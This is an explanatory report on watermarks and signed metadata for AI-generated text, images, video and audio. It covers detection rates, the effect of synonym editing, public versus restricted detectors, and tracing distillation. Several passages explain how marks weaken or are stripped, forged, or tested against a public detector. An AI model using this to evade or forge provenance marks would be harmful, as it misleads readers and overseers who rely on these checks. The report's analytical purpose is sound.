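At a target false positive rate of 1%, textGrain's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). Rijo reports that OpenAI described the rates for mathematics as "substantially lower", and the text of its announcement gave no percentages. Lower rates are expected there because a derivation leaves few words to choose from. The psychology figures therefore reflect performance on favourable material, and a teacher of history or law should expect lower detection rates, though how much lower is unknown.

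The editing tests used 400-token texts. The detection rate was 92% before editing, so these were probably not the same passages as in the psychology test. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced the rate to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%. OpenAI also warns that translation weakens the mark, but only the synonym test has figures.

The fall is steep, even though only a quarter of the words were replaced, because each replacement removes that word's own evidence of the watermark and also changes the seed for the tokens that follow. If the seed came from the last four tokens, as in Google's version of SynthID-Text, replacing a tenth of the tokens at random would leave 59% of them (0.9^5) with a usable score. Replacing a quarter would leave 24% (0.75^5).

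Synonym swaps are close to the worst case for detection, for a given number of changed words, because they are scattered through the text. Rewriting one paragraph in four changes just as many words but leaves the other three paragraphs intact. Assuming roughly normal scores, a text that started with a 92% chance of detection would still have about a two-in-three chance after that kind of rewrite. An ordinary writer's revisions fall somewhere between these patterns. Anthropic's assurance that light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely" may well be true of Claude, but OpenAI's test suggests that it can push many texts below the detection threshold.

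Part of textGrain's fragility comes from its design. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee worked out when it is possible for any detector to find a watermark in a long, edited text of *n* tokens. They assumed that the share of tokens that keep their mark shrinks as *n*^(−*p*), and that the model's uncertainty, one minus the probability of its top choice, shrinks as *n*^(−*q*). Aaronson's scheme is detectable when 2*p* + *q* < 1, but textGrain is detectable only when *p* + *q* < 1/2.

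The two conditions agree when the model is very uncertain about each token (*q* = 0) and diverge as it grows more certain. If a text has 10,000 tokens and the model is about 99% sure of each one, *q* is 1/2. Aaronson's watermark would then reach its limit when about 10% of the tokens still carried the mark, while textGrain would be at its limit before any editing. The theory ignores constant factors, so the example shows how the schemes scale but can't predict a detection rate. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace the loss to the small, fixed number of alternative tilts that textGrain prepares for each token. Saving randomness need not weaken detection this much, since they give a toy scheme that saves the same amount and stays detectable where textGrain does not. They also propose a detector whose miss rate falls faster with text length than that of OpenAI's simple sum.

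OpenAI reported that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures. According to Fan, OpenAI's Astra model showed no practically meaningful loss on several benchmarks with the watermark on. The company said it would add details to its technical report and release the technology as open source. Mistral included textGrain in its own comparison two months later, so others can evidently run the scheme already.

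### Keyrings and TextOrca

On December 2, 2026, Mistral began watermarking its output and published a new watermark, Keyrings, and a detector, TextOrca. According to Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, each token comes from Gumbel sampling, Aaronson's method.

Keyrings handles repeated answers differently from textGrain. Mistral holds many sets of secret keys, called keyrings, and the software secretly picks one for each request. Two users who ask the same question will usually get different keyrings and so different answers. Within one answer, the key still has its full effect on each word. Mistral tested the scheme with 1 to 64 keyrings. An optional setting mixes private randomness into each draw, which makes answers more varied and the watermark slightly harder to detect.

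The keyring that produced a text is unknown at detection, and trying several raises the chance of a false positive. If the detector tested 64 keyrings separately, each at a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 6% of unmarked texts would match at least one by chance. Any reported result has to account for the number of keyrings tested.

TextOrca reports its result as a p-value, the probability that an unmarked text would score at least as high by chance. Token scores in unmarked text follow a known distribution, so a formula can convert their weighted sum into a p-value without the training examples that SynthID-Text's Bayesian detector needs. Mistral describes the p-value as conservative, meaning it errs towards calling a text unmarked. A p-value of 0.001 means that one unmarked text in a thousand would score this high, not that the text has a 99.9% chance of being Mistral's.

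In Mistral's tests, the two main versions of Keyrings detected between 91% and 95% of marked responses at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The responses were 256 tokens long, or about 190 words, and came from a model Mistral calls ML4. Keyrings did better than SynthID-Text, textGrain and the scheme in *TextSeal2* (2026), the successor to the TextSeal watermark, and also did so on two open-weight Qwen models. The comparison was "at matched diversity cost", meaning that Mistral tuned the schemes so that repeated answers were about equally similar under each. This is sensible because any of these watermarks becomes easier to detect if its operator accepts less variety. But in OpenAI's tests, too, the company's own method matched or beat the others, and neither company is a neutral judge. Mistral has at least published its figures and test conditions. It also had the mathematical guarantees checked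 in Lean, a proof-checking language, though such a proof can't show how much of the signal survives editing.

Much of Mistral's watermarking work concerns speculative decoding, a common way to make models faster. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them in one pass and keeps those it accepts. The checking step normally uses fresh random numbers, which can interfere with a watermark that depends on random numbers generated from a key. Turning off speculative decoding would avoid the problem but make every answer more expensive to produce. Mistral reports that Keyrings works under speculative decoding with little loss of serving efficiency, and it measured detection both with and without speculative decoding.

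Mistral certainly uses a watermark in production, but it is less clear whether that watermark is Keyrings. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* mentions a watermarking solution that the company released as open source in the summer, then the new scheme, and then says the marking feature "builds on this". That wording makes Keyrings likely but not certain, so the 91–95% should be treated as a result for the published scheme, not as a measured rate for text from Mistral's chat app.

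The mark is always on in that app, Vibe, including for other companies' models that Mistral hosts there. It is off by default in the API and in Studio, Mistral's platform for developers, because some customers may want to apply their own marking system. Companies that run Mistral's software on their own machines have to supply their own secret values, and Mistral's public detector presumably can't recognise the resulting marks. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben*, adds that Mistral leaves source code, transcripts and scanned text unmarked, and that for code it relies on European Commission guidelines.

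### The three watermarks compared

| | Claude | ChatGPT and Codex | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain | Probably Keyrings |
| Announced | August 2026 | October 2026 | December 2026 |
| On by default | Worldwide, including the API | Only in the EU; optional in the API | In Vibe; optional in the API and Studio |
| Published detection rate | None | 80% at 200 tokens, 95% at 400 | 91–95% at 256 tokens (Keyrings) |
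| False positive target | None published | 1% | 0.1% |
| Test material | None published | Psychology passages | Responses from ML4 |
| After editing | No figures | 66% with 10% of words replaced, 17% with 25% (from 92%) | Weaker after heavy rewording or translation |
| Who can check a text | Approved organisations | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Anyone |

The detection rates in the table can't be used to rank the watermarks. The texts differ in subject and length, they come from different models, and Mistral allowed a tenth as many false positives. As a rough estimate, textGrain's 80% and 95% would drop to about 53% and 81% at Mistral's stricter threshold if marked and unmarked texts had normally distributed scores with the same spread. The drop would be smaller if the scores of marked passages vary a lot, as they probably do. There is no detection rate to compare for Claude,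 although its watermark has the widest default coverage of the three.

### What a teacher or an editor may conclude

If a student's 300-word essay tests positive for OpenAI's watermark, an OpenAI model very probably chose many of the words, provided the false positive rate really is 1% and marked essays are not rare in the class. The student may have asked ChatGPT to write the essay, written it in Polish and had ChatGPT translate it, or pasted in a model's summary of a book and built on it. The watermark is the same in all these cases, so a school that allows translation but forbids ghostwriting can't use the result to tell which happened. The school can settle that only from the student's account and earlier drafts.

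Mistral's detector does not separate marked text from the unmarked text around it, so an entire document can test positive because of one part. For example, it might flag a 3,000-word feature whose author used a model only for the summary box. Checking the article section by section would help locate the marked part, but detection is less reliable on shorter text, and each additional test adds another chance of a false positive.

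How informative a negative result is depends mostly on whether the output would have been watermarked and how much it would have been edited. Suppose a teacher thinks there is a 50% chance that a student in the EU used ChatGPT with the watermark on. A negative result on 400 tokens lowers that to about 5% if the student would have handed in the output unchanged, but only to about 46% if the student would have replaced a quarter of the words with synonyms. For a student in Canada, a negative result isn't evidence either way, because OpenAI doesn't watermark ChatGPT text there by default.

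An editor should therefore never advertise a negative result as proof that a person wrote the piece. But if a company knows its staff use one watermarked product, checking for that watermark will catch some of the pages they published without revising.

### Objections from users and lawyers

Authorship has caused the most complaints. *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (Waters, 2026) reported that some Claude users worried about how others would interpret the mark on text that Claude had only edited, translated or formatted. Anthropic replied that a mark shows that Claude processed a text, not necessarily that Claude wrote it. *Provenance, Not Proof*, a United Nations University analysis, likewise considers the policy narrower than suggested by coverage that called it a transparency milestone.

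The law firm Holland & Hart takes the complaint further in *Claude Leaves a Mark*, warning that a brief written by a lawyer and sent to Claude only for grammar, style, translation or proofreading may carry the same type of signature as one that Claude drafted. This is right for translation and could be nearly right for a thorough revision of style. It seems overstated for grammar alone, because words copied from the original carry almost no signal. But many people who ask a model to "proofread" get back much more than corrections, and they may not notice how many of their words have changed.

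The outcome is unfair to non-native speakers, as OpenAI feared before 2024. A detector will probably miss a native speaker's text if Claude only fixed the typing errors, but flag the text of a colleague who writes in Portuguese and has Claude translate it. Anthropic's distinction between processing and authorship is correct, but it protects the colleague only if whoever reads the detection result knows and accepts it.

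*AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes loss of precision as the "foundational criticism" of text watermarks. On this view, a model should choose the word that fits best and not the one that suits a key. Anthropic answers that the watermark never pushes Claude towards a word it wouldn't have considered anyway, such as "nubilous" for "overcast". Mistral and OpenAI also report no meaningful loss of quality on benchmarks. The objection is stronger for contracts and statutes, where two words that a model treats as interchangeable may differ in law. But an unmarked model also picks between such words at random, so a lawyer has to check the wording in either case.

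The lack of a choice is harder to defend. Anthropic cites the law and the technical difficulty of limiting the mark to one region, yet OpenAI confined its default to the EU two months later and said this would give it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". This suggests that a regional limit was possible at least for the chat app, though the comparison isn't quite fair because Anthropic also marks API text, and a developer's product may have readers anywhere. The drawback of OpenAI's choice is that the watermark doesn't help a teacher in Toronto.

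### The dispute over restricted detectors

Most people who might want to check a text for Claude's or ChatGPT's watermark can't. Stellman (2026) complains about this in the title of *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. The programmer Tim Bray objects that providers decide who may check. In *Text Watermarking* (2026), he expects them to offer a checking service, "Or not, if they decide you're not entitled to do that". ArentFox Schiff adds that nobody can independently confirm a result, because only the company that holds the key can run the test. This matters most to someone accused on the basis of a watermark. A student, for example, can challenge a human witness or a plagiarism report that names its source, but can't repeat a watermark test.

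OpenAI kept its detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives", according to Rijo. If the public ran a million human texts through a detector with a 1% false positive rate, it would label about 10,000 of them AI-written, and many of the people checking would not know how to interpret the result. Security is another common reason for keeping detectors private, since someone trying to remove or forge a watermark could use the detector to check whether the attempt had worked. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* that a public detector adds a real but limited risk, and they question whether companies need to keep detectors fully private.

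Anyone can use Mistral's detector through a web page or an API, though the company admits that it produces both false positives and false negatives. *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata* (Williams, 2026) reports that the company doesn't keep submitted files, which removes one reason for an author to avoid checking a draft. If public access doesn't lead to widespread false accusations or a trade in text forged to carry Mistral's watermark, the case for closed detectors will look weaker. However, Mistral's text may attract too little attention to show what would happen with a public detector for ChatGPT's.

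OpenAI's concern about errors is reasonable, but restricting access solves only part of the problem. A university with approved access would get the same false positives as a member of the public, and its mistakes do more harm because it can punish people. The university should give anyone it accuses the score, the threshold and the passage tested, and let a second approved organisation repeat the test. If it used Claude's detector, it could not yet give them an error rate.

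## Watermarks and signed metadata on images, video and audio

Image watermarks survive editing far better than text watermarks, mainly because a picture has more room for a signal. A 300-word essay has about 400 tokens, many of which have few plausible alternatives. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, and viewers won't notice tiny changes to most of them. Google announced SynthID-Image, which uses this room, in August 2023 and applies it to all the images its AI models produce. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *SynthID-Image*. OpenAI, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Korean internet company Kakao have since adopted SynthID, and OpenAI combines it with C2PA metadata.

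### How SynthID-Image marks a picture

SynthID-Image adds a watermark after the picture has been generated, whereas SynthID-Text changes how a model picks its words. A neural network called the encoder makes small changes to the pixels. A second network, the decoder, later checks for those changes without needing the original picture or the prompt.

The two networks learn together. The encoder marks a picture, the training software applies a random edit such as a crop or compression, and the decoder has to distinguish the result from an edited picture without the mark. Training minimises the average of

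ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*x*)), −1), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*.

Here *x* is the picture, *f* the encoder, *τ* the edit and *g* the decoder, which should output +1 for a marked picture and −1 for an unmarked one. ℓ is the penalty for a wrong output. The constraint limits how different the marked picture may look from the original. Raising *ε* makes the watermark easier to detect after an edit but also easier to see.

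Google set *ε* by eye, because automatic measures of image quality missed flaws that people noticed at once. The developers compared marked and unmarked versions side by side and aimed for a setting at which they could identify the marked one only about half the time. For SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partner companies, outside raters looked at single pictures and reported any visible flaws. Across 10,000 ratings, the watermark added fewer flaws than any of the seven rival methods tested. Logos, pixel art and nearly uniform pictures are the hardest to mark because they have little texture to hide the changes, and the system can skip some of them.

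Because Google marks finished pictures, it can use one decoder for all its image models, including future ones, whereas a watermark built into the generation process would need a new detector for each design. However, every marked picture differs slightly from what the model made. The encoder also adds a delay, which Google tries to keep below 10% of the generation time. The decoder's speed matters even more, since Gowal and colleagues expect platforms and search engines to run it on most of the content that people share online.

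SynthID-O can also hide a 136-bit message (the payload), which can identify the company or model that made the picture. After everyday edits, the decoder reads 99.59% of the bits correctly. If the errors were independent, it would read all 136 bits correctly only 57% of the time (0.9959^136). The errors probably cluster in a few badly damaged pictures, which would make complete readings more common, and a company can repeat important bits to protect them. Google keeps detection separate from the payload, so the decoder can still detect a watermark when it can't read the whole message.

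### How the detector reaches a decision

The image decoder is a trained network whose scores follow no known formula, so Google has to measure its false positive rate on real pictures. Gowal and colleagues recommend comparing each new picture with a stored set of unmarked ones. If *m* of the *n* stored pictures score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is

(1 + *m*) / (*n* + 1).

Suppose Google stores 9,999 unmarked pictures and none of them scores as high as the new one. The p-value is then 1 in 10,000, the lowest possible with a set of that size. To support a false positive rate of one in a million, Google would need about a million stored pictures, and they would have to resemble the pictures people submit. Comparing the new picture's score with those of a set of marked pictures shows whether it is unusually low for a marked picture. The detector can abstain when neither comparison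 is decisive.

### Detection after everyday edits

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit that anyone can make on a phone or computer. They ran each edit once at a random strength and once at the most severe setting that still left a usable picture. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged an average of 0.1% of unmarked pictures across the severe edits. The table gives detection rates for SynthID-O and for WAM, a watermark from Meta that came second overall.

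| Kind of edit | SynthID-O, random strength | SynthID-O, most severe | WAM, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, such as brightness and filters | 100% | 100% | 84.00% |
| Noise | 99.98% | 99.96% | 100% |
| Overlaid text or logos | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.38% |
| Spatial, such as crops and rotations | 99.98% | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Several edits combined | 99.96% | 98.06% | 55.96% |
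| All edits | 99.98% | 99.72% | 83.37% |

Of the single types of edit, crops and rotations weaken the rival methods most, probably because they move the signal away from where the decoder checks for it. StegaStamp, an older watermark, withstands compression perfectly, but its detection rate drops to about 15% under severe spatial edits. SynthID-O loses almost nothing under those edits. Combined edits are hardest for nearly all the methods, and even SynthID-O then misses about one marked picture in 50. By contrast, OpenAI's text watermark usually went undetected once synonyms had replaced a quarter of the words.

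These results are Google's own, and the test used photographs of ordinary things, which are easier to mark than logos or drawings. When the researchers kept the photographs at their original size, usually smaller than 512 by 512 pixels, detection under severe edits was lower, though still above 97%. SynthID-O is the partners' version, so the rates for Gemini's images may differ. Still, the margins over the other methods are so large that SynthID is very likely the better choice for pictures that people share without trying to hide anything.

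Even a 0.1% false positive rate can be too high for automatic labelling when watermarked pictures are rare. If a photo site checked a million pictures and only 1,000 had the watermark, about half of its flags would be wrong. Google hasn't published the false positive rate of its public detector, but says on the help page that in very rare cases the detector reports a watermark in content that never had one.

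### Deliberate removal and forgery

A person might remove a watermark to pass off an AI picture as a photograph, or forge one to discredit a real photograph. For example, a politician's supporters could add a SynthID mark to a genuine photo of a bribe and then dismiss the photo as AI-generated. The difficulty of both attacks depends on what the attacker has access to. Someone who can only submit pictures to a detector knows much less than someone with a copy of the decoder, or with marked and unmarked versions of the same picture.

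Google's main protection is therefore to keep both networks on its own servers and limit how often outsiders can query the detector. It also trained the encoder to fit each mark to its picture, so a mark lifted from one picture is unlikely to work on another. To guard against forgery, Gowal and colleagues suggest that the company also store a compact fingerprint of every picture it generates and accept a watermark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint. But storing the fingerprints costs money, and the chance of a false match grows with the database.

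Google can update the decoder whenever it learns of a new attack, but it can't change the watermarks on pictures already in circulation. If an early encoder turns out to be easy to imitate, the pictures it marked will stay in doubt.

Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult. Google tested SynthID against weak AI tools that rebuild a picture from scratch, but Gowal and colleagues don't claim that it withstands strong ones. Outside tests also suggest that heavy manipulation can defeat the watermark. Researchers at the University of Waterloo reported in 2025 that they had removed it from most of the pictures they tried, though Google disputed their success rate. SynthID will detect most AI pictures that people simply repost, but a newsroom shouldn't expect it to detect those from a well-equipped propagandist.

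### Video and audio

Google puts a video's watermark in the pixels of every frame, as Google DeepMind (2024) explained when it began marking the output of its Veo model. A clip cut down to a few seconds therefore still carries the mark. For audio, the encoder slightly changes the frequencies in the recording. Both video and audio can be marked while they are being generated, so the delay matters less than it does for images.

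The detector checks a video's sound and images separately. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives the example of a result that shows a watermark in the audio between the ten- and twenty-second marks and none in the visuals. If someone had replaced one answer in a genuine interview with a cloned voice, a result like this would help viewers locate the fake part, whereas a single yes or no for the whole file would not.

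Google has published much less about accuracy for audio and video. Gowal and colleagues expect their advice on deployment and attacks to apply to audio, but they report detection rates only for still images.

### How C2PA metadata works

C2PA, known publicly as Content Credentials, is the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include AI companies, camera makers and news organisations. For example, when ChatGPT generates a picture, OpenAI's software writes a manifest, a record of which AI model created the picture and when.

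The software then computes a hash of the image data, a short number that works like a fingerprint. Changing even one pixel produces a completely different hash. The hash goes into the manifest and ties the record to this particular picture. (The calculation leaves out the part of the file that holds the manifest, since the manifest can't contain a hash of itself.)

Next, OpenAI signs the manifest with a private key that only it has and attaches a certificate that names the company and contains the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the signature, but producing a new one requires the private key.

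To check the file, a program verifies the signature, recomputes the hash and checks whether the certificate's issuer is on C2PA's trust list. The signature no longer matches if someone has changed "AI model" to "camera" in the manifest, and the hash no longer matches if someone has copied the manifest to another picture. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, lists four possible results. A manifest is "valid" if the signature and hash are right and "trusted" if the signer is also on the list. The other two are "invalid" and "not present".

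An editing program that supports C2PA adds a new signed manifest that refers to the old one, so the file accumulates a history. A program that doesn't support C2PA either drops the manifest or leaves one that no longer matches the picture.

C2PA is very good at exposing changes to a file's provenance record (its manifest) but can't stop anyone from deleting it. Many websites strip metadata from uploads to save space or to protect privacy, since a photo's metadata can include where it was taken. The picture then looks like a file that never had credentials, and the checker reports "not present". The standard allows a watermark or fingerprint to lead the checker to a stored copy of the lost manifest, but this works only if somebody has kept that copy and the checker can locate it.

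A valid signature proves who made the statements in the manifest, but not that they are true. OpenAI therefore tells developers in its guide to check the issuer's name before attributing a picture to any company.

### Why OpenAI uses both

OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata to its images in 2024 and added SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API in May 2026. The table shows how the metadata and the watermark perform in common situations.

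| What happens | C2PA metadata | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Usually survives |
| A platform strips metadata on upload | Lost | Usually survives |
| Someone crops the picture in a program without C2PA support | Lost or invalid | Usually survives |
| The picture is almost a single colour | Unaffected | May be missing from the start |
| Someone manipulates the picture heavily | Lost or invalid | May be lost |

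The watermark covers the most common ways of losing the manifest, screenshots and uploads, which happen to nearly every picture that spreads online. But an intact manifest gives the issuer, the model and the time of creation, and OpenAI's checker may return a SynthID match without the model or date. OpenAI warns developers not to infer a user's account or prompt from either result.

Combining watermarks with signed metadata still leaves gaps. Pictures that OpenAI generated before May 2026 have no SynthID mark, so nothing identifies them once their metadata is gone. Audio has had SynthID since July 31, 2026, but OpenAI's checker looks for C2PA only in images, so it has no second way to identify a sound file whose watermark has degraded. The two layers also don't fail independently, because manipulation heavy enough to damage a picture's watermark will almost certainly have destroyed its metadata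 already.

### What social platforms do with the marks

Few people will upload a picture to a checking site before believing it, so the marks help most if the platform where the picture appears reads them and displays a label. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) concedes that labels "only help where people encounter content".

Social platforms often failed to label AI-generated content in 2025. In October, The Washington Post uploaded a fake video from OpenAI's Sora that carried Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and they had to click on the description to see the notice. Around the same time, the publication Indicator tested several platforms with more than 500 AI-generated posts, and the platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them.

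Both tests are a year old, and platforms may have improved since. They also measured whether viewers saw a label, not whether the marks survived. A platform can delete the metadata and still show a label if it reads the manifest first. It can also leave a SynthID mark intact but never check for it. An unchecked mark is easier to fix because a later check can still find it, whereas deleted metadata is missing from every copy people download.

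### From ten billion marked items to a public detector

Google had watermarked more than 10 billion items when it launched its SynthID Detector for early testers in May 2025. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* put the figure at over 20 billion. By May 2026, the total was over 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio. In October, Google reported more than 180 billion images and videos, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

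The number of marked items has grown, but the counts may not be comparable. Gowal and colleagues counted "images and video frames", while Google's later announcements count images and videos. A one-minute clip at 24 frames per second is 1,440 items by the first method and one by the second. If the two 2026 figures use the same method, SynthID marked about 570 million new items a day between May and October.

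Part of the increase came from other companies. NVIDIA became the first partner in early 2025, marking videos from its Cosmos models. OpenAI followed in 2026, Kakao has also joined, and Apple is due to be next. For a while this made checking harder, because each company's tool recognised only its own marks. The Gemini app couldn't identify a picture from ChatGPT, and OpenAI's checker couldn't identify one from Gemini, even though both carried SynthID.

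The SynthID Detector, which Google opened to everyone on October 7, 2026, recognises the marks of all four companies. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, welcomes this but objects that people have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Google confirmed that the tool cannot be used without one. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that each user has a daily limit and that the terms forbid bulk checks by software. Google deletes uploads after returning the result but keeps a signature of each file for 24 hours.

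An open detector lets a local reporter or a voter check a suspicious picture without Google's approval, and lets someone accused of faking a photo repeat the test. But evaders and forgers can also use it to check whether their attempts have worked, as they can with text detectors.

Google's restrictions reduce this risk but do not remove it. For still pictures, the detector answers only yes or no, which is less useful to an evader than a score that rises or falls with each change. The daily limit and the sign-in make it harder to run the thousands of automatic checks that would help someone develop a general removal tool. They do little to stop a person who is willing to keep testing changes to a single picture. The remaining risk seems acceptable, because a determined evader could also use a model with no watermark, while ordinary users have no substitute for the detector.

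The ban on bulk checks does more harm to defenders. According to Rijo, Google reports about a million verification requests a day, or roughly one for every 570 newly marked items. Manual checks will therefore never reach most marked content, and a newspaper can't use the public site to screen every photo its readers send. OpenAI offers automatic checks through its API and considers requests for higher limits case by case, but that service detects only OpenAI's marks.

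### What "no watermark found" means

A negative result from Google's detector means it did not confidently detect a SynthID signal in the file. The picture may come from a camera, from an AI company that doesn't use SynthID, or from a model someone runs at home. It may also be an AI picture made before the company adopted the watermark, or a marked one that has lost its signal. Gowal and colleagues' method allows for an uncertain answer, but the public site gives only two results, so doubtful cases presumably count as "not detected".

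As with text, the value of a negative result depends on where a fake would have come from. Suppose an editor thinks there is a 50% chance that a picture is AI-generated. If half of all such fakes still carried a readable SynthID mark, a negative result would lower the chance to 33%. If the likely culprit is a group that runs its own model without a watermark, the chance stays at 50%. The editor can make the check a little more informative by finding the earliest and largest copy of the file, which is more likely to have kept its watermark and metadata.

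Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains that a detected mark means Google's AI created or edited "all or part" of the content. A genuine news photo can therefore test positive if someone used Gemini to remove a lamp post from it, as can a generated image of an event that never happened.

A photographer who wants to prove that a photo is real needs evidence from the moment of capture, which a watermark detector cannot provide. Some cameras now provide it by signing their pictures with C2PA. According to Google, its Pixel 10 was the first smartphone to do this in its built-in camera app, and in 2026 the company announced the same for video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10. An intact signature from such a phone is much better evidence of a genuine photo than a negative SynthID result, but it proves only that the camera recorded the picture, which could be a photo of a screen.

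## Using a text watermark to detect copying of a model

A text watermark can also help a company find out whether someone has trained another model on its model's output, a practice known as distillation. A developer has a "teacher" model answer many prompts, then trains a "student" model to predict those answers token by token. The student picks up some of the teacher's skills for much less than it would cost to develop them from scratch. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but disputes arise when a company distils a competitor's model without permission.

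### Why developers call it a security problem

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that a student model trained on a teacher model's answers is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Some safeguards, such as the classifiers that check Claude's answers, run on Anthropic's servers outside the model, so a student can't learn them by imitating answers. If the developer releases the student's weights, nobody can monitor how people use it.

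Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distillation can help a model reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic gives no figures for this. It also has a commercial interest in stopping cheap copies and uses distillation to argue for US export controls on chips, but its motives don't affect the point about missing safeguards.

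### How TextSeal marks text and finds marked passages

Meta published *TextSeal* in May 2026 as a watermark for both identifying text and detecting distillation. It uses Gumbel sampling with two secret keys and picks one at random for each token, so that repeated answers can differ. By default, it picks the first key 90% of the time. The detector has no record of which key was used for each token, so it scores the token under both and adds 0.9 times the first score to 0.1 times the second.

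The detector also uses a small helper model to estimate where several tokens were plausible, and gives more weight to the tokens in those positions. In one of Meta's tests, this weighting lowered the typical p-value of a marked text from about 1 in 63,000 to about 1 in 1.6 million.

To find a marked passage inside a longer document, the detector scores overlapping windows of 50 tokens, 100 tokens, 200 tokens and so on. A 12,000-token document has about 960 windows, and one of them may score high by chance. To correct for this, the detector multiplies the best window's p-value by the number of windows, and then by three because it also tests the whole text and combinations of windows. A p-value of one in a billion becomes about three in a million, which is still strong evidence.

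Meta hid 400 watermarked tokens in Wikipedia text to test whether they could be detected. Testing the whole document at once failed when it exceeded about 4,000 tokens, but searching it one window at a time still worked at 12,000. In an 8,000-token document, the window search also worked when Meta split the watermarked text into three pieces, but it weakened with five pieces of about 80 tokens each. A page pasted from a model is therefore much easier to detect than sentences from a model scattered through someone's own writing.

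### How a student inherits the mark

Suppose a marked teacher solving a maths problem has written "we can now", and "write" and "express" would be equally good next words. Under a given key, the watermark always favours the same word after those three tokens, say "express". A student trained on thousands of such solutions learns to prefer "express" slightly in that position. It learns many other small preferences in the same way, and together they follow the key, even though the student's developer has never seen the key. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) called this effect radioactivity in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, and found that training on unmarked text leaves traces that are hard to detect in most realistic situations.

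The test in *TextSeal* feeds each marked solution to the student, records the student's most likely next token at every position, and scores these predictions with the key. A model that never trained on marked text has no information about the key, so its predictions average 1, as unmarked text does. A student that has learned to favor the tokens the key favors scores slightly higher. Each three-token context counts only once per solution, because otherwise the student could score well by copying a marked word from earlier in the same text.

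This test requires the student's top prediction at every position. Anyone can get that from an open-weight model, but a rival's chat service normally doesn't provide it. The tester also needs the key and the marked transcripts, so a company would have to keep what it sent to suspicious accounts. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes tests for four situations, depending on whether the tester has the model and whether they know the training text. The basic approach for a closed model is to have it write new text and run the ordinary watermark detector on that text.

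### The distillation experiment

Meta's teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, and its student was the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. The teacher generated solutions to 5,000 maths problems that the student had failed to solve. Meta kept the solutions that were complete, free of long repetitions and apparently correct, then fine-tuned a separate copy of the student on the solutions generated with each watermark. Before this training, the student scored 64.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

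| Watermark on the teacher | Solutions used | GSM8K score afterwards | p-value for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel sampling | 1,991 | 78.8% | 1.6 × 10^−25 |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 79.9% | 1.5 × 10^−36 |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 75.2% | 2.9 × 10^−14 |
| None | 2,400 | 75.5% | – |

For Gumbel sampling, the test statistic is the detector's usual score, summed over the student's predictions instead of a text's own tokens. TextSeal uses a weighted version. Elsewhere, *TextSeal* gives a p-value of 3.7 × 10^−110 for what appears to be the same TextSeal student, without explaining the difference. Either value rules out chance. The ranking is less certain, because TextSeal's student was trained on more data than the Gumbel student. When Meta equalised the amounts, Gumbel sampling left the strongest trace.

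The trace is faint, and these p-values are tiny because Meta scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million predictions per watermark. With 1.4 million predictions, the Gumbel student's p-value corresponds to an average score of only about 1.009. At that strength, 100,000 predictions would give a p-value of about 0.003, and 10,000 would give 0.19, which is too high to be evidence of copying.

The conditions also favoured detection. Every solution in the student's fine-tuning data carried the mark, and Meta had the exact training text and tested the student without training it further. Both models come from the Qwen family, whereas a rival's model may split text into different tokens, which would make its predictions harder to match to the key. The experiment shows that the mark can pass from teacher to student, but it doesn't give a detection rate for commercial models.

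### What a positive result would prove

A positive result means that the student learned from text marked with the company's key, but its developer may have collected that text from the web without any secret campaign to copy the model. Gemini's marked text has been spreading online since 2024, and Claude's is now spreading too, so any developer that trains on web pages will collect some of both. If 0.1% of a 20-trillion-token training set carried one company's mark, that would be 20 billion tokens, about 2,500 times as many as Meta's TextSeal student saw. Nobody has shown whether such a small share would leave a detectable trace, but an accused company could reasonably raise the possibility. Sander and colleagues caution that their method may not be able to show that anyone used the marked model itself.

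The accuser could answer this objection by comparing the marked transcripts it sent to the suspected accounts with a similar set it sent to other customers. Marked web text should raise the student's score on both sets about equally, while training on the suspected accounts' transcripts should raise its score on the first set more. The accuser could also reserve a separate key for suspected accounts, so that ordinary web text would never match it.

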